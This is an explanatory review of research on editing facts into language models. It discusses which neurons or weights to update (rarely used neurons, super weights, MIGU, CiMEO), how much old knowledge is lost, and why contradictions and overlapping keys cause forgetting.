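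This conflicts with *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in LLMs* (2024), which also removes small activations and reports minimal degradation at 40–50% sparsity in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models. That method sets individual small numbers to zero throughout the model, while Song and colleagues remove feed-forward neurons and whole attention heads. Song and colleagues also say they record the output of each neuron's activation function. In a gated model, that could be only one of the two values that the model multiplies to get the activation, so a neuron could look small when its activation is large. Activation size may therefore be a better guide than their results suggest. However, it doesn't account for the weights that the activation passes through, and *WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that relying on size alone leads to significant approximation errors.

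The alternative is to rank units by attribution, which Song and colleagues compute as the activation times the gradient of the next token's log-probability. They keep the sign, so they first remove the neurons that lower the probability of that token. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully. The scores are BLEU, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

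| Share removed | By smallest activation | By lowest attribution | By lowest corrected attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.52 | 26.52 | 26.52 |
| 10% | 14.95 | 20.73 | 29.30 |
| 20% | 16.97 | 7.78 | 27.80 |
| 40% | 15.80 | 5.00 | 26.08 |
| 60% | 11.97 | 3.59 | 21.66 |

Plain attribution beats activation size when 10% of the units go, but does much worse after that. Song and colleagues explain that removing some neurons changes the attribution of the others, especially in later layers, so scores from the intact model become misleading. Their corrected score adds a second term:

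corrected attribution = *aᵢgᵢ* + ½ × |*aᵢ*| × √(Σₖ *gₖ*²)

The sum runs over all the neurons in the layer, so the square root is the same for each of them, and the correction by itself would rank them by activation size. If the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3-8B all had gradients of similar magnitude, the correction would be about 60 times as large as the attribution it corrects. The corrected ranking should then be almost the same as the ranking by activation size, yet the two differ widely in the table. This may be because a few neurons have very large gradients, which would fit the concentrated influence that Shilov and colleagues found.

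The figures for how many units can be removed also need some caution. Song and colleagues describe the loss with 60% removed as within 5%, but the BLEU score fell from 26.52 to 21.66, a drop of 4.86 points, or 18% of the original score. BLEU is also a noisy measure of whether knowledge has survived. In an example about eating watermelon seeds, the intact model's answer scored 6.73 and the answer with 10% of the units removed scored 1.70, although Song and colleagues judged the second answer fluent and truthful.

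Removing feed-forward neurons hurt performance less than removing attention heads did. In Phi-2, removing 80% of the neurons, chosen by corrected attribution, lowered the score from 33.9 to 27.3, while removing 80% of the heads lowered it to 18.9.

An editor couldn't use even a perfect ranking of this kind to identify spare neurons, because it applies to one token at a time. The appendix to *Attribution-based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* shows that Phi-2 can skip different units for the words "You", "will" and "grow". If a method skips 60% of neurons at each token and the choices are independent, it skips only 0.6% of neurons (0.6¹⁰) on ten tokens in a row. Real choices aren't independent, but a model can skip most of its neurons at every token and still need nearly all of them over a long text.

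### Neurons that serve rare inputs

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that a dead neuron may respond to a pattern too rare to appear in their sample. How large a sample would rule that out? Suppose a neuron fires on average once in 10 million tokens. If the tokens are independent, the chance that a sample of *N* tokens misses it is

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^*N* ≈ *e*^(−*N*/10,000,000)

If a neuron fires on average once every 10 million tokens, a sample of 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 20 million has a 14% chance. A 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once takes about 30 million tokens, and a 99% chance takes about 46 million. An editor looking for unused neurons has to check many at once, which takes a larger sample. If a model has 1,000 such neurons, a 95% chance of seeing every one of them fire takes about 99 million tokens.

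These figures are optimistic, because rare patterns cluster. A neuron that responds to Icelandic place names might fire 50 times in one article, then not again for a long time. If it still averages one firing per 10 million tokens, such an article appears once every 500 million tokens, and a sample needs about 1.5 billion tokens to have a 95% chance of including one.

Training text is far larger than any of these samples. Voita and colleagues put OPT's at 180 billion tokens. A neuron that fires once in a billion tokens would have fired about 180 times in that text, which may well be enough for it to learn something, but a sample of 20 million tokens would have a 98% chance of missing it. The count of dead neurons in OPT is therefore an upper limit on the number that do nothing.

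Some neurons may never fire on any text. Those neurons are spare, but ordinary finetuning can't use them, because a ReLU neuron gets no gradient on any of its weights when its output is zero.

### Single weights that can ruin a model

At the opposite extreme, some models depend heavily on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on standard tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the first, accuracy fell only to 69.22%.

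Yu and colleagues call this a super weight, and found between one and six in each model they list. All of them are outgoing weights of feed-forward neurons, mostly in early layers. In Llama-7B, the super weight's neuron has an unusually large activation, which the weight amplifies into an enormous value at one coordinate of the residual stream. That value persists through the later layers. Removing the super weight makes the model favour very common tokens. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous value without the weight recovered only about two-fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in some other way.

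In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions Yu and colleagues published. In five other models, removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. In OLMo-1B, nine positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples, so this kind of heavy use doesn't depend on the input, unlike the activity of most heads and neurons.

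Mixture-of-experts models have a similar imbalance. These models divide the feed-forward block into separate sub-networks, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that an extremely small number of experts are crucial.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether such weights can be trained usefully. They finetuned OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, and allowed only the 4,096 largest weights to change. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%, about the level of guessing. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the feed-forward output matrices, accuracy rose to 64.18%. Only a few of the 4,096 largest weights can be super weights in the original sense, so the failure may come from changing large weights in general. Training the random weights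 worked even though they were not selected for low use, so avoiding the most critical weights may account for part of any benefit editors get from choosing underused ones.

### Total room

Researchers can also estimate how much a model could store in total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random data. Random data has no patterns to generalise from, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised it. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

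The figure depends on the setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained another family of very small transformers on random labels and measured 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 with a slightly different fit. It describes these as amounts the models stored, not as upper limits.

Both figures are far more than an editor needs. Choosing one city out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so 1,000 facts of the form "this landmark is in that city" take about 10,000 bits. A model with 100 million parameters could hold 360 million bits by the first estimate and 78 million by the second, so the new facts would need between 0.003% and 0.013% of the total. The model may already be full, since its training text usually contains far more than it could memorise, but an ideal editor would still have to overwrite only that share of what the model holds. If 1,000 edits do much more damage than this, a lack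 of total capacity isn't the reason.

But these estimates don't help an editor find a free neuron. Morris and colleagues trained all the weights together and divided the total information stored by the number of weights, so 3.6 bits is an average and doesn't describe any particular weight. The construction by Nichani and colleagues shows that many facts can share the same matrix entries, so a model can have spare capacity without having any blank entries.

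The average also doesn't apply to a single neuron. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, an ungated neuron has 8,192 incoming and outgoing weights. At 3.6 bits each, they would hold about 29,500 bits, enough for nearly 3,000 landmarks. But a neuron can only add its one outgoing vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. With ReLU, a neuron that pushes the output towards "Paris" can vary how strongly it does so, but it can't by itself push towards "Rome" for a different landmark.

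## What happens when new facts are written into rarely used neurons?

Clemente and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 1,000 new facts and allowed only its least used neurons to change. The model still recalled more than 98% of the facts it had learned just before, compared with about 93% after ordinary finetuning, which changes every weight. Randomly chosen neurons preserved the old facts about as well, so the benefit may come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing underused neurons.

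### Four ways to choose the neurons

Every strategy in the study masks gradients in the same way, by setting those of all unselected neurons to zero before each optimiser step. A neuron here is one output coordinate of a matrix, and selecting it lets the optimiser change the weights that produce that coordinate.

(A zero gradient doesn't always freeze a weight completely. Adam also moves weights according to a running average of earlier gradients, and some versions shrink all weights slightly at each step. An exact freeze requires a fresh optimiser with the shrinking turned off.)

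The strategies differ in how they rank neurons. Let *Hₙ* be neuron *n*'s historical gradient, which Clemente and colleagues add up while the model trains on the old facts. Let *Gₙ* be the size of its gradient in one backward pass on the new facts, before any weights change. The editor selects *N* of the *M* neurons, and rank 1 is the smallest value.

- plastic neurons = {*n* : rank(*Hₙ*) ≤ *N*}, the *N* neurons with the smallest historical gradient
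- stubborn neurons = {*n* : rank(*Hₙ*) > *M* − *N*}, the *N* neurons with the largest historical gradient
- candidate neurons = {*n* : rank(*Gₙ*) > *M* − *N*}, the *N* neurons with the largest gradient on the new facts
- specific neurons = the *N* neurons with the largest *Gₙ* after removing the stubborn neurons

The table shows the result for six hypothetical neurons when *N* is 2.

| Neuron | Historical gradient | Gradient on the new facts | Selected as |
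|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 2 | plastic |
| E | 2 | 1 | plastic |
| F | 5 | 7 | candidate, specific |
| G | 6 | 3 | specific |
| H | 9 | 9 | stubborn, candidate |
| I | 10 | 4 | stubborn |

Neuron H responds most strongly to the new facts, but the old facts also affected it strongly, so the specific strategy skips it and selects G. This strategy excludes as many neurons as it selects. GPT-2 small has 82,944 units by this count, so at *N* = 20,000 the strategy first excludes the 20,000 most stubborn units (24%) and then selects 20,000 from the other 62,944.

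### The experiment on GPT-2 small

The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test model editing. Clemente and colleagues used about 17,000 of its simple statements, such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French". Few of these facts were already stored in GPT-2 small, and the researchers could extract only 600 known facts from the pretrained model. They also used a larger GPT model to generate facts about imaginary people, such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", to test whether a classifier could tell new facts from familiar and conflicting ones.

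In the main experiment, they first trained the model on 2,000 "old" facts and recorded each neuron's historical gradient. To find the candidate neurons, they ran one backward pass on 1,000 "new" facts, none of which contradicted the old ones. They then trained the model on the new facts with each mask in turn, selecting between 2,000 and 20,000 neurons, and measured accuracy on both sets. They repeated this five times with different facts.

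With ordinary finetuning, the model lost about 140 of the 2,000 old facts. With plastic neurons it lost fewer than 40, even when 20,000 neurons could change. Candidate and stubborn neurons did slightly more damage than plastic ones, but they needed far fewer neurons to learn the new facts. Clemente and colleagues judged that specific neurons gave the best balance, because they learned efficiently and still kept most of the old facts. (Facts that contradicted earlier ones caused much more damage with every strategy.)

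*Cognitive Aware Incremental Knowledge Update of Large Language Models*, a master's thesis by Clemente (2024), describes an earlier version of the experiment and calls plastic neurons "free" and stubborn neurons "busy". Changing 4,000 busy neurons was enough to match full finetuning on the new facts, while about 20,000 free neurons were needed. The labels may not match the later paper's exactly, because in a separate editing experiment the thesis gives the same figures for 8,000 busy neurons as the paper gives for 8,000 candidate neurons.

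The full finetuning baseline also differs, keeping only 60% of the old facts in the thesis but about 93% in the paper. The least used neurons kept about 98% in both, so the advantage of plastic neurons over full finetuning was about 38 percentage points in the thesis and 5 in the paper. The thesis's higher learning rate (10⁻³, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the paper) is a likely cause, because larger steps disturb the model more, though other settings may have differed too. Finetuning the whole model with even smaller steps might reduce the gap further.

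### Why did random neurons do as well?

Random selection preserved the old facts about as well as plastic selection did. Clemente attributes this to sparsity, since changing fewer neurons generally affects the output less, no matter which neurons they are. If this is the whole explanation, measuring historical gradients doesn't help protect old facts.

However, the random control is a weaker test than it seems, because most neurons in the model were little used. The thesis found that the great majority had accumulated almost no gradient during training on the old facts, while a few had accumulated a lot. If 6,000 of the 82,944 neurons were heavily used, a random set of 20,000 would contain only about 1,450 of them, so random selection also writes mostly into little-used neurons. The result suggests that finding the very least used neurons has little benefit, but heavily used ones may still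 be worth avoiding.

The stubborn neurons are a better contrast, and they did cause slightly more loss, but the two sets also differed in other ways. With the same number of neurons, the stubborn set learned more of the new facts, so its weights may simply have had a larger effect on the model overall. The stubborn and plastic neurons also lie in different parts of the network, so comparing them is partly comparing attention units with feed-forward units. The thesis found the highest concentration of stubborn neurons in the attention output matrix of the first layer. In the other layers, most were in the matrix that produces queries, keys and values, and the feed-forward matrices had the fewest.

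Sets with equal numbers of neurons can also have different numbers of weights. In GPT-2 small, a query coordinate has 768 incoming weights and a coordinate of the feed-forward block's output has 3,072. A set of 8,000 neurons would have 6.1 million weights if each neuron had 768, and considerably more if many belonged to the feed-forward output. Since 768 is the minimum for any unit and most stubborn neurons are in attention, the plastic set probably had at least as many weights as the stubborn set. A shortage of weights is therefore unlikely to explain why the plastic set learned slowly.

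A more decisive experiment would compare low-gradient, random and high-gradient neurons drawn in the same proportions from each matrix. It would adjust the learning rate or the length of training until the model had learned the same share of the new facts with each set, perhaps 95%, and then count how many old facts it still knew. If the model retained more old facts with the low-gradient set, underuse would be an advantage. If it retained the same number with all three, the original result would come from sparsity or from smaller effects on the model. Finetuning every weight at a lower learning rate, to the same 95%, would test whether sparsity helps.

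### Plastic neurons learn slowly

Plastic neurons learn less even though they have enough room for the new facts. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, the 6.1 million weights in a set of 8,000 neurons could hold about 22 million bits, while 1,000 simple facts need only about 10,000 bits. In the thesis's test with 20,000 neurons selected, plastic neurons reached the same accuracy as busy ones but took more passes through the data. Full finetuning was the fastest.

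The size of the gradient offers a simple explanation. For a small change to the weights, the loss falls by roughly the sum of each weight's gradient times its change. Adam moves weights by similar amounts if their gradients are consistent, so the fall is approximately

fall in loss ≈ learning rate × sum of |gradient| over the selected weights

All the CounterFact statements have a similar form, so a neuron that had small gradients on the old facts is likely to have small gradients on the new ones too. Changing that neuron therefore has little effect on the old facts, but it is also a slow way to learn the new ones.

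A made-up example shows why this may not help an editor. Suppose that changing a stubborn neuron by 1 unit has an effect of 1 on each of the new and old facts, while changing a plastic neuron by 1 unit has an effect of 0.1 on each. The editor needs a total effect of 1 on the new facts.

- Ten plastic neurons, each changed by 1, have a total effect of 10 × 0.1 = 1 on the new facts, because training makes their effects point the same way. Their effects on the old facts have unrelated signs and partly cancel, leaving about √10 × 0.1 = 0.32.
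- Ten stubborn neurons, each changed by 0.1, also have a total effect of 10 × 0.1 = 1 on the new facts and about 0.32 on the old ones.

The two edits do the same damage. Here the benefit comes from spreading the change over ten neurons, and the editor could get the same benefit from stubborn neurons by using a smaller learning rate. A neuron is a better choice only if its effect on the new facts is large compared with its effect on the old ones. The specific strategy roughly selects for such neurons, which may be why it gave the best balance.

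The slow learning also suggests that the program ranked neurons by gradient magnitude, even though the paper's appendix omits the absolute value signs. If the program had summed signed gradients, the "plastic" set would have included neurons that training had pushed hard in one direction, and those should have learned quickly.

### The winning subnetwork

Clemente and colleagues suspected that some neurons are well suited to learning facts in general. They related this to Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could learn about as well if trained on its own.

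Researchers trained a model on 10,000 facts and identified the neurons that received the most gradient. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on different facts, allowing only those neurons to change. With 8,000 of these neurons, the model learned nearly 100% of the new facts. It learned only about 40% when the researchers instead used 8,000 neurons that had been underused in the first run.

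The thesis raises another possible explanation for the earlier results. Busy neurons may have learned new facts quickly because training on the old facts had already adapted them to the task. The fresh copy had not been trained on the old facts, and its high-gradient neurons still learned the new ones much better.

Random neurons also did relatively well. Clemente and colleagues suggest that a few "anchor" neurons from the preferred subnetwork are enough, which is plausible because a random set of 8,000 would contain about 770 of the 8,000 preferred neurons. Random selection can therefore combine good preservation with faster learning than plastic selection, which is another reason to doubt that an editor should look for the least used neurons.

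The test doesn't show that the subnetwork could work alone, since all the other neurons still process the text. It also uses only one kind of short statement. Clemente and colleagues describe the preferred neurons as heavily used during pretraining, but they identified these neurons by finetuning on 10,000 facts. Neurons that are good at learning these statements may not be the ones that pretraining used most.

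### Neurons kept out of the old facts

If new facts cause damage by overwriting old ones, storing the two in separate neurons should prevent it. To test this, Clemente used a trial run on 10,000 facts to find the 20,000 neurons with the largest gradient totals, and reserved them for new facts. Clemente froze these neurons while the model learned the 2,000 old facts, so learning those facts could not change them. The model then learned the 1,000 new facts using only neurons from this reserved set.

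Writing new facts into the reserved, rarely used neurons still harmed the model's recall of old facts, and did so more than writing into free neurons had in the original experiment. The difference grew as more neurons changed. However, the model learned the new facts better with the reserved neurons than with the free ones.

Clemente concludes that neurons interfere with one another through their connections. An old fact may depend on a neuron's output even if learning the fact never changed that neuron. Suppose a neuron in an early layer helps the model recognise personal names, and training on "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" adjusts a later layer that uses the neuron's output. If the early neuron then changes to store another fact, the later layer receives a different input and the model may no longer produce "French".

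The growing difference may have a second cause. Clemente notes that reserving more neurons for new facts leaves fewer for the old ones, which could make the old facts less secure even before any update. But this would apply only if the reserve grew with the number of updated neurons, and the thesis describes freezing 20,000. The reserved neurons also had the largest gradients, so changing them probably had large effects. Repeating the test with low-gradient neurons would show how much of the damage came from that choice.

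Even so, the experiment is good evidence against using training history alone to judge which neurons are safe to change. Training on the old facts had changed none of the reserved neurons' weights, yet changing those weights later still did harm.

### Larger models and untracked knowledge

Clemente and colleagues repeated the main experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. All the strategies preserved the tracked facts even better than in GPT-2 small, but selecting between 2,000 and 20,000 neurons was no longer enough to learn the new facts well. Learning improved when they multiplied the learning rate by ten, selected ten times as many neurons, or trained for 50 passes through the data.

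This need for more neurons is less surprising given the size of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, or 691,200 units by the same count. A set of 20,000 is 2.9% of them, compared with 24% in GPT-2 small, while a set of 200,000 is 29%. The learning rates for GPT-2 XL were also much lower. Clemente and colleagues tried rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, at most a fiftieth of the rate for GPT-2 small, and chose among them by how well full finetuning learned 10,000 facts. They acknowledge that a rate suited to the whole model may be too low when only some neurons can change.

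A separate comparison, which included the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, covered full finetuning and LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Both methods could often add new facts while preserving the old ones when the two didn't contradict each other. Careful neuron selection may therefore have little visible damage to prevent in larger models.

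But the damage may only be harder to see. Clemente and colleagues call the better results for GPT-2 XL "deceptive", because 2,000 facts are a small part of what the model stores, and they couldn't measure the effects on the rest. The results for plastic neurons in GPT-2 small have the same problem. They used the same 2,000 facts to choose the neurons and to test for damage, so the accuracy figure wouldn't fall if the model lost a fact from pretraining, such as the capital of Peru.

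An editor needs to know how a change affects facts and text that weren't used to choose the neurons. A better test would choose neurons from their history on one set of facts, then measure the model's accuracy on other facts it knew from pretraining and its loss on general text. It would also test rephrased versions of the new facts. The thesis tests rephrasings only when it edits existing facts. For added facts, it measures accuracy on the original statements, so a model could score well by learning those exact sentences.

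### Writing into the units that respond most

Other researchers make nearly the opposite choice and update the units that respond most strongly to the new material. *Unlocking Continual Learning Abilities in Language Models* (2024) introduces a method of this kind called MIGU, short for magnitude-based gradient updating. For a matrix *W* and an input *x*, the method computes a magnitude for each output coordinate:

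*nᵢ* = ‖*Wᵢ* · *x*‖₁

Here *Wᵢ* is the row of weights that produces coordinate *i*. For a single token, the magnitude is the absolute value of the output. The program stores these magnitudes during the forward pass. After the backward pass, it masks the gradients of the rows with smaller magnitudes, and the optimiser updates the other rows.

MIGU assumes that different tasks produce different patterns of output magnitude. If translation and arithmetic produce large outputs in different rows, training on arithmetic will leave the translation rows mostly unchanged. Plastic neurons are defined by a record of earlier training, but MIGU doesn't need one. It most resembles the candidate strategy of Clemente and colleagues, but uses activation instead of gradient.

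A row can have a large output without being specific to the new task. A neuron with a large activation on all text would pass MIGU's test every time, and changing it could affect every task. Selecting by magnitude can also pick neurons that are switched off. If the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron produce −8, the magnitude is 8 but the activation is zero, so the neuron takes up a place in the selection while its weights get no gradient.

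*Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) uses MIGU as a baseline but updates only the top 0.1% of parameters, to match the sparsity of the paper's own method. In a matrix with 4,096 output coordinates, that would be about four rows. Any selection rule leaves nearly all the weights unchanged at this sparsity, so good retention alone would be weak evidence that the rule selects the right parameters.

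A more recent method works with single weights. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, divide instructions into six categories from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to classify learning goals: memory, understanding, application, analysis, evaluation and creation. The language model itself assigns each instruction to a category by answering a multiple-choice question. For each category *c*, the method then scores every weight *θₖ* by its average gradient magnitude over *M* sample instructions:

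*Aₖ* = (1/*M*) × Σₘ |∂*L*(*xₘ*, *yₘ*)/∂*θₖ*|, where *L* = −log *p*(*yₘ* | *xₘ*)

Here *xₘ* is an instruction and *yₘ* is its category label. The top *p*% of weights in each matrix become the category's subnetwork. During later training, a classifier sends each instruction to one of the six subnetworks, and only that subnetwork's weights change. The method, CiMEO, also saves memory because the optimiser stores its running averages only for the selected weights.

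Jiang and colleagues tested CiMEO by training on 1.4 million instructions in sequence. They report that it reduced forgetting and had the highest average score of the methods they compared on five benchmarks covering programming, exam-style questions and mathematics. This test is far larger than one using 1,000 short facts, and its results support choosing weights with large gradients on the relevant material over weights with small ones.

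They also report that the subnetworks of different categories overlap by less than 0.002%. How surprising this is depends on whether the figure is a share of all the model's weights or only of the selected weights. Two unrelated sets that each contain a share *p* of all the weights would be expected by chance to have *p*² of all the weights in common. If *p* is 0.45%, that is about 0.002%, so the reported overlap would be unremarkable as a share of all the weights. As a share of the selected weights, the overlap expected by chance is *p* itself, so 0.002% would be strikingly low, especially as some weights matter for almost any text.

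These subnetworks also may not carry out the functions they are named after. The loss in the formula measures how well the model names an instruction's category, so a weight with a large gradient may help the model recognise that a request calls for analysis without having any role in the analysis. Jiang and colleagues caution that the separation they observed doesn't prove strict functional independence.

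CiMEO needs a random control, just as plastic neurons do. Subramanian and colleagues improved OLMo-1B's accuracy on science questions by training a few thousand randomly chosen weights, so sparse training can work without measuring how much the weights are used. To show that its gains come from the six subnetworks, CiMEO would have to outperform random subnetworks of the same size, with the instructions divided among them in the same way.

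CiMEO wouldn't protect one fact from another. The Eiffel Tower's location and Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue would probably both count as memory, so CiMEO would send them to the same subnetwork, where a new fact could interfere with those the model had already learned there.

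## What happens when the new fact contradicts a stored one?

When Clemente and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 1,000 facts that contradicted ones it had just learned, it forgot most of the other facts they were tracking. This happened no matter which neurons they allowed to change, including the plastic ones.

The model trained on the contradictions in a third stage, after the 2,000 old facts and the 1,000 new ones. Each conflicted with one of the new facts. For example, after learning that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French, the model might train on the statement that it is English. None of the contradictions concerned the 2,000 old facts, so a perfectly local update would not have changed them.

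Clemente and colleagues repeated the last stage with only 100 or 10 contradictions. They also ran two established editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, which calculate a weight change directly instead of reaching it by ordinary training. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of old facts the model still recalled, followed by the percentage of contradictions it learned.

| What changed | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
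|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
| 8,000 plastic neurons | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| 20,000 plastic neurons | 73.5 / 75.2 | 31.7 / 58.6 | 7.7 / 99.6 |
| 20,000 random neurons | 68.8 / 94.4 | 47.4 / 87.4 | 23.5 / 99.5 |
| 20,000 stubborn neurons | 44.9 / 100 | 43.5 / 99.9 | 18.5 / 99.2 |
| 8,000 candidate neurons | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
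| ROME | 89.1 / 24.0 | 43.1 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 / 0.0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 19.8 |

With 1,000 contradictions and 20,000 neurons, every set learned more than 99% of the contradictions, so the sets can be compared at equal success. Plastic neurons preserved the fewest old facts, 7.7%, compared with 18.5% for stubborn neurons and 23.5% for random ones. This is the most direct comparison in the study, although the sets differ in how many attention units they contain, and it counts against choosing neurons for their low historical gradient. Plastic neurons look safer only with 10 contradictions, where they also learned less.

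The model also forgot old facts while learning few or none of the contradictions. With 100 contradictions and 8,000 plastic neurons, it learned 6% of the contradictions and forgot more than half of the old facts. With 4,000 plastic neurons, it learned none and recalled only 76% of the old facts.

Even successful updates often didn't carry over to rephrased prompts. After full finetuning on 1,000 contradictions, the model gave the new answer to 99% of the original prompts but only 44% of rephrased ones. When finetuning changed only 20,000 plastic neurons, the model gave the new answer to 22% of rephrased prompts.

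### ROME, MEMIT and larger models

Clemente and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of their scores for keeping old facts, learning contradictions and answering rephrasings. This mean is close to zero if any of the three scores is. With 1,000 contradictions, candidate neurons scored 0.345, MEMIT 0.177 and ROME 0.106. MEMIT kept three times as many old facts as candidate neurons did, and scored lower only because it learned so few contradictions. Clemente and colleagues acknowledge that the methods balance these goals differently and aren't directly comparable.

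MEMIT is designed for thousands of edits at once, so a success rate of zero on 10 edits suggests that it wasn't working properly in this setting. Its good retention with 10 and 100 edits is therefore no evidence of safety, because a model that hasn't changed keeps its old facts. ROME's results are more informative. The model lost over half of the old facts after 100 ROME edits, which shows that the problem isn't confined to gradient training.

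Larger models had the same problem. In GPT-2 XL, recall of the old facts fell substantially with every selection strategy, both with 2,000 to 20,000 neurons and with ten times as many. It fell even in runs where the model failed to learn the contradictory facts. GPT-J also lost old facts under both full finetuning and LoRA. Both models mostly kept the old facts when the new ones contradicted nothing.

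### Is the contradiction itself to blame?

Clemente and colleagues conclude that neural networks have a fundamental difficulty with contradictions. In their experiments, however, full finetuning needed about twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictions as to learn ordinary new facts, and more training can change the weights more.

A rough calculation shows why contradictions take longer to learn. Suppose the model gives "French" a probability of 0.99 and "English" a probability of 0.0001, so the score for "French" is 9.2 higher. To give "English" a probability of 0.99, training has to raise its score to about 4.6 above that of "French", which changes the gap by 13.8. For an unfamiliar person, the model might instead spread its probability evenly over 20 languages. The score of the right one then has to rise only 7.5 above the others to reach 0.99. The contradiction needs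 a change 1.8 times as large, even though both facts are equally simple.

The LoRA runs are some evidence that longer training isn't the whole explanation. They used the same training settings for contradictions and for ordinary new facts, and contradictions still did far more damage, although the model learned them less well. But the same number of steps can change the weights by different amounts, because the weights move further when successive gradients point in similar directions than when they partly cancel.

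The order of training may matter too. The ordinary new facts came in the second stage, and the contradictions came in the third, after the old facts had already been through one update. The number of contradictions also had an unexpected effect: full finetuning on 10 left fewer old facts intact than full finetuning on 1,000. If each contradiction added damage, 1,000 should be much worse than 10. The damage may instead come from training hard on a very small set of sentences, regardless of their content.

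A better control would add a third stage with 1,000 ordinary new facts and measure both recall of the old facts and the total distance the weights have moved throughout training. If recall is the same at equal distances for new facts and contradictions, the size of the weight change causes the loss. If recall is lower for contradictions at every distance, they cause some loss that the size of the change doesn't explain. The same comparison with 10 ordinary facts would show whether training on a small set is enough to cause the collapse.

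It would also help to include made-up people about whom the model happens to make a confident wrong guess. Correcting such a guess requires a large change in the scores but contradicts nothing the model was taught. If these corrections did as much harm as contradictions, the harm would come from reversing a confident prediction, not from contradicting a stored fact.

### Overlap between new and stored keys

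Two studies from 2026 explain how training on one fact can damage an unrelated one. Both test new facts that don't contradict stored ones, so they can only suggest what went wrong in GPT-2.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it had already stored and 8,000 new ones. Its accuracy on other stored facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new ones. When the training data contained only stored facts, final accuracy was 96%. New facts can therefore do considerable damage without contradicting anything, and the damage here was greater than in the experiments on GPT-2.

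To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the identifiers reduced it by no more than 4. If the model had run out of capacity, both sets should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

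They then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of identifiers. Before any training, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's internal vectors for each kind of name resembled its vectors for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table gives the last-layer similarities and the loss of accuracy after training on 10,000 facts.

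| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real places (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The explanation uses the same associative memory as the construction by Nichani and colleagues, where each fact pairs a subject's key *k* with an answer's vector *u*. One training step on a new fact with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject by

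change in score = η × *u_y* · (*u_a* − *ū*) × (*k*_new · *k*_old)

Here η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar keys. An identifier in place of Bergadena produces an equally strong push, but it affects Milan less.

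Over many new facts, the random pushes on one old fact build up roughly in proportion to the typical overlap times the square root of the number of facts. This estimate matches the order of the four rows, but it fails across different numbers of facts if the overlap is the similarity in the table. The pushes from a million identifiers would build up to at least 0.45 × 1,000 = 450, while those from 10,000 realistic names would reach at most 100, even if their keys matched perfectly. Yet the model loses at most 4 points with the million identifiers and 10.3 with the 10,000 names. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative. A better measure of overlap would probably leave out whatever nearly all the model's vectors have in common.

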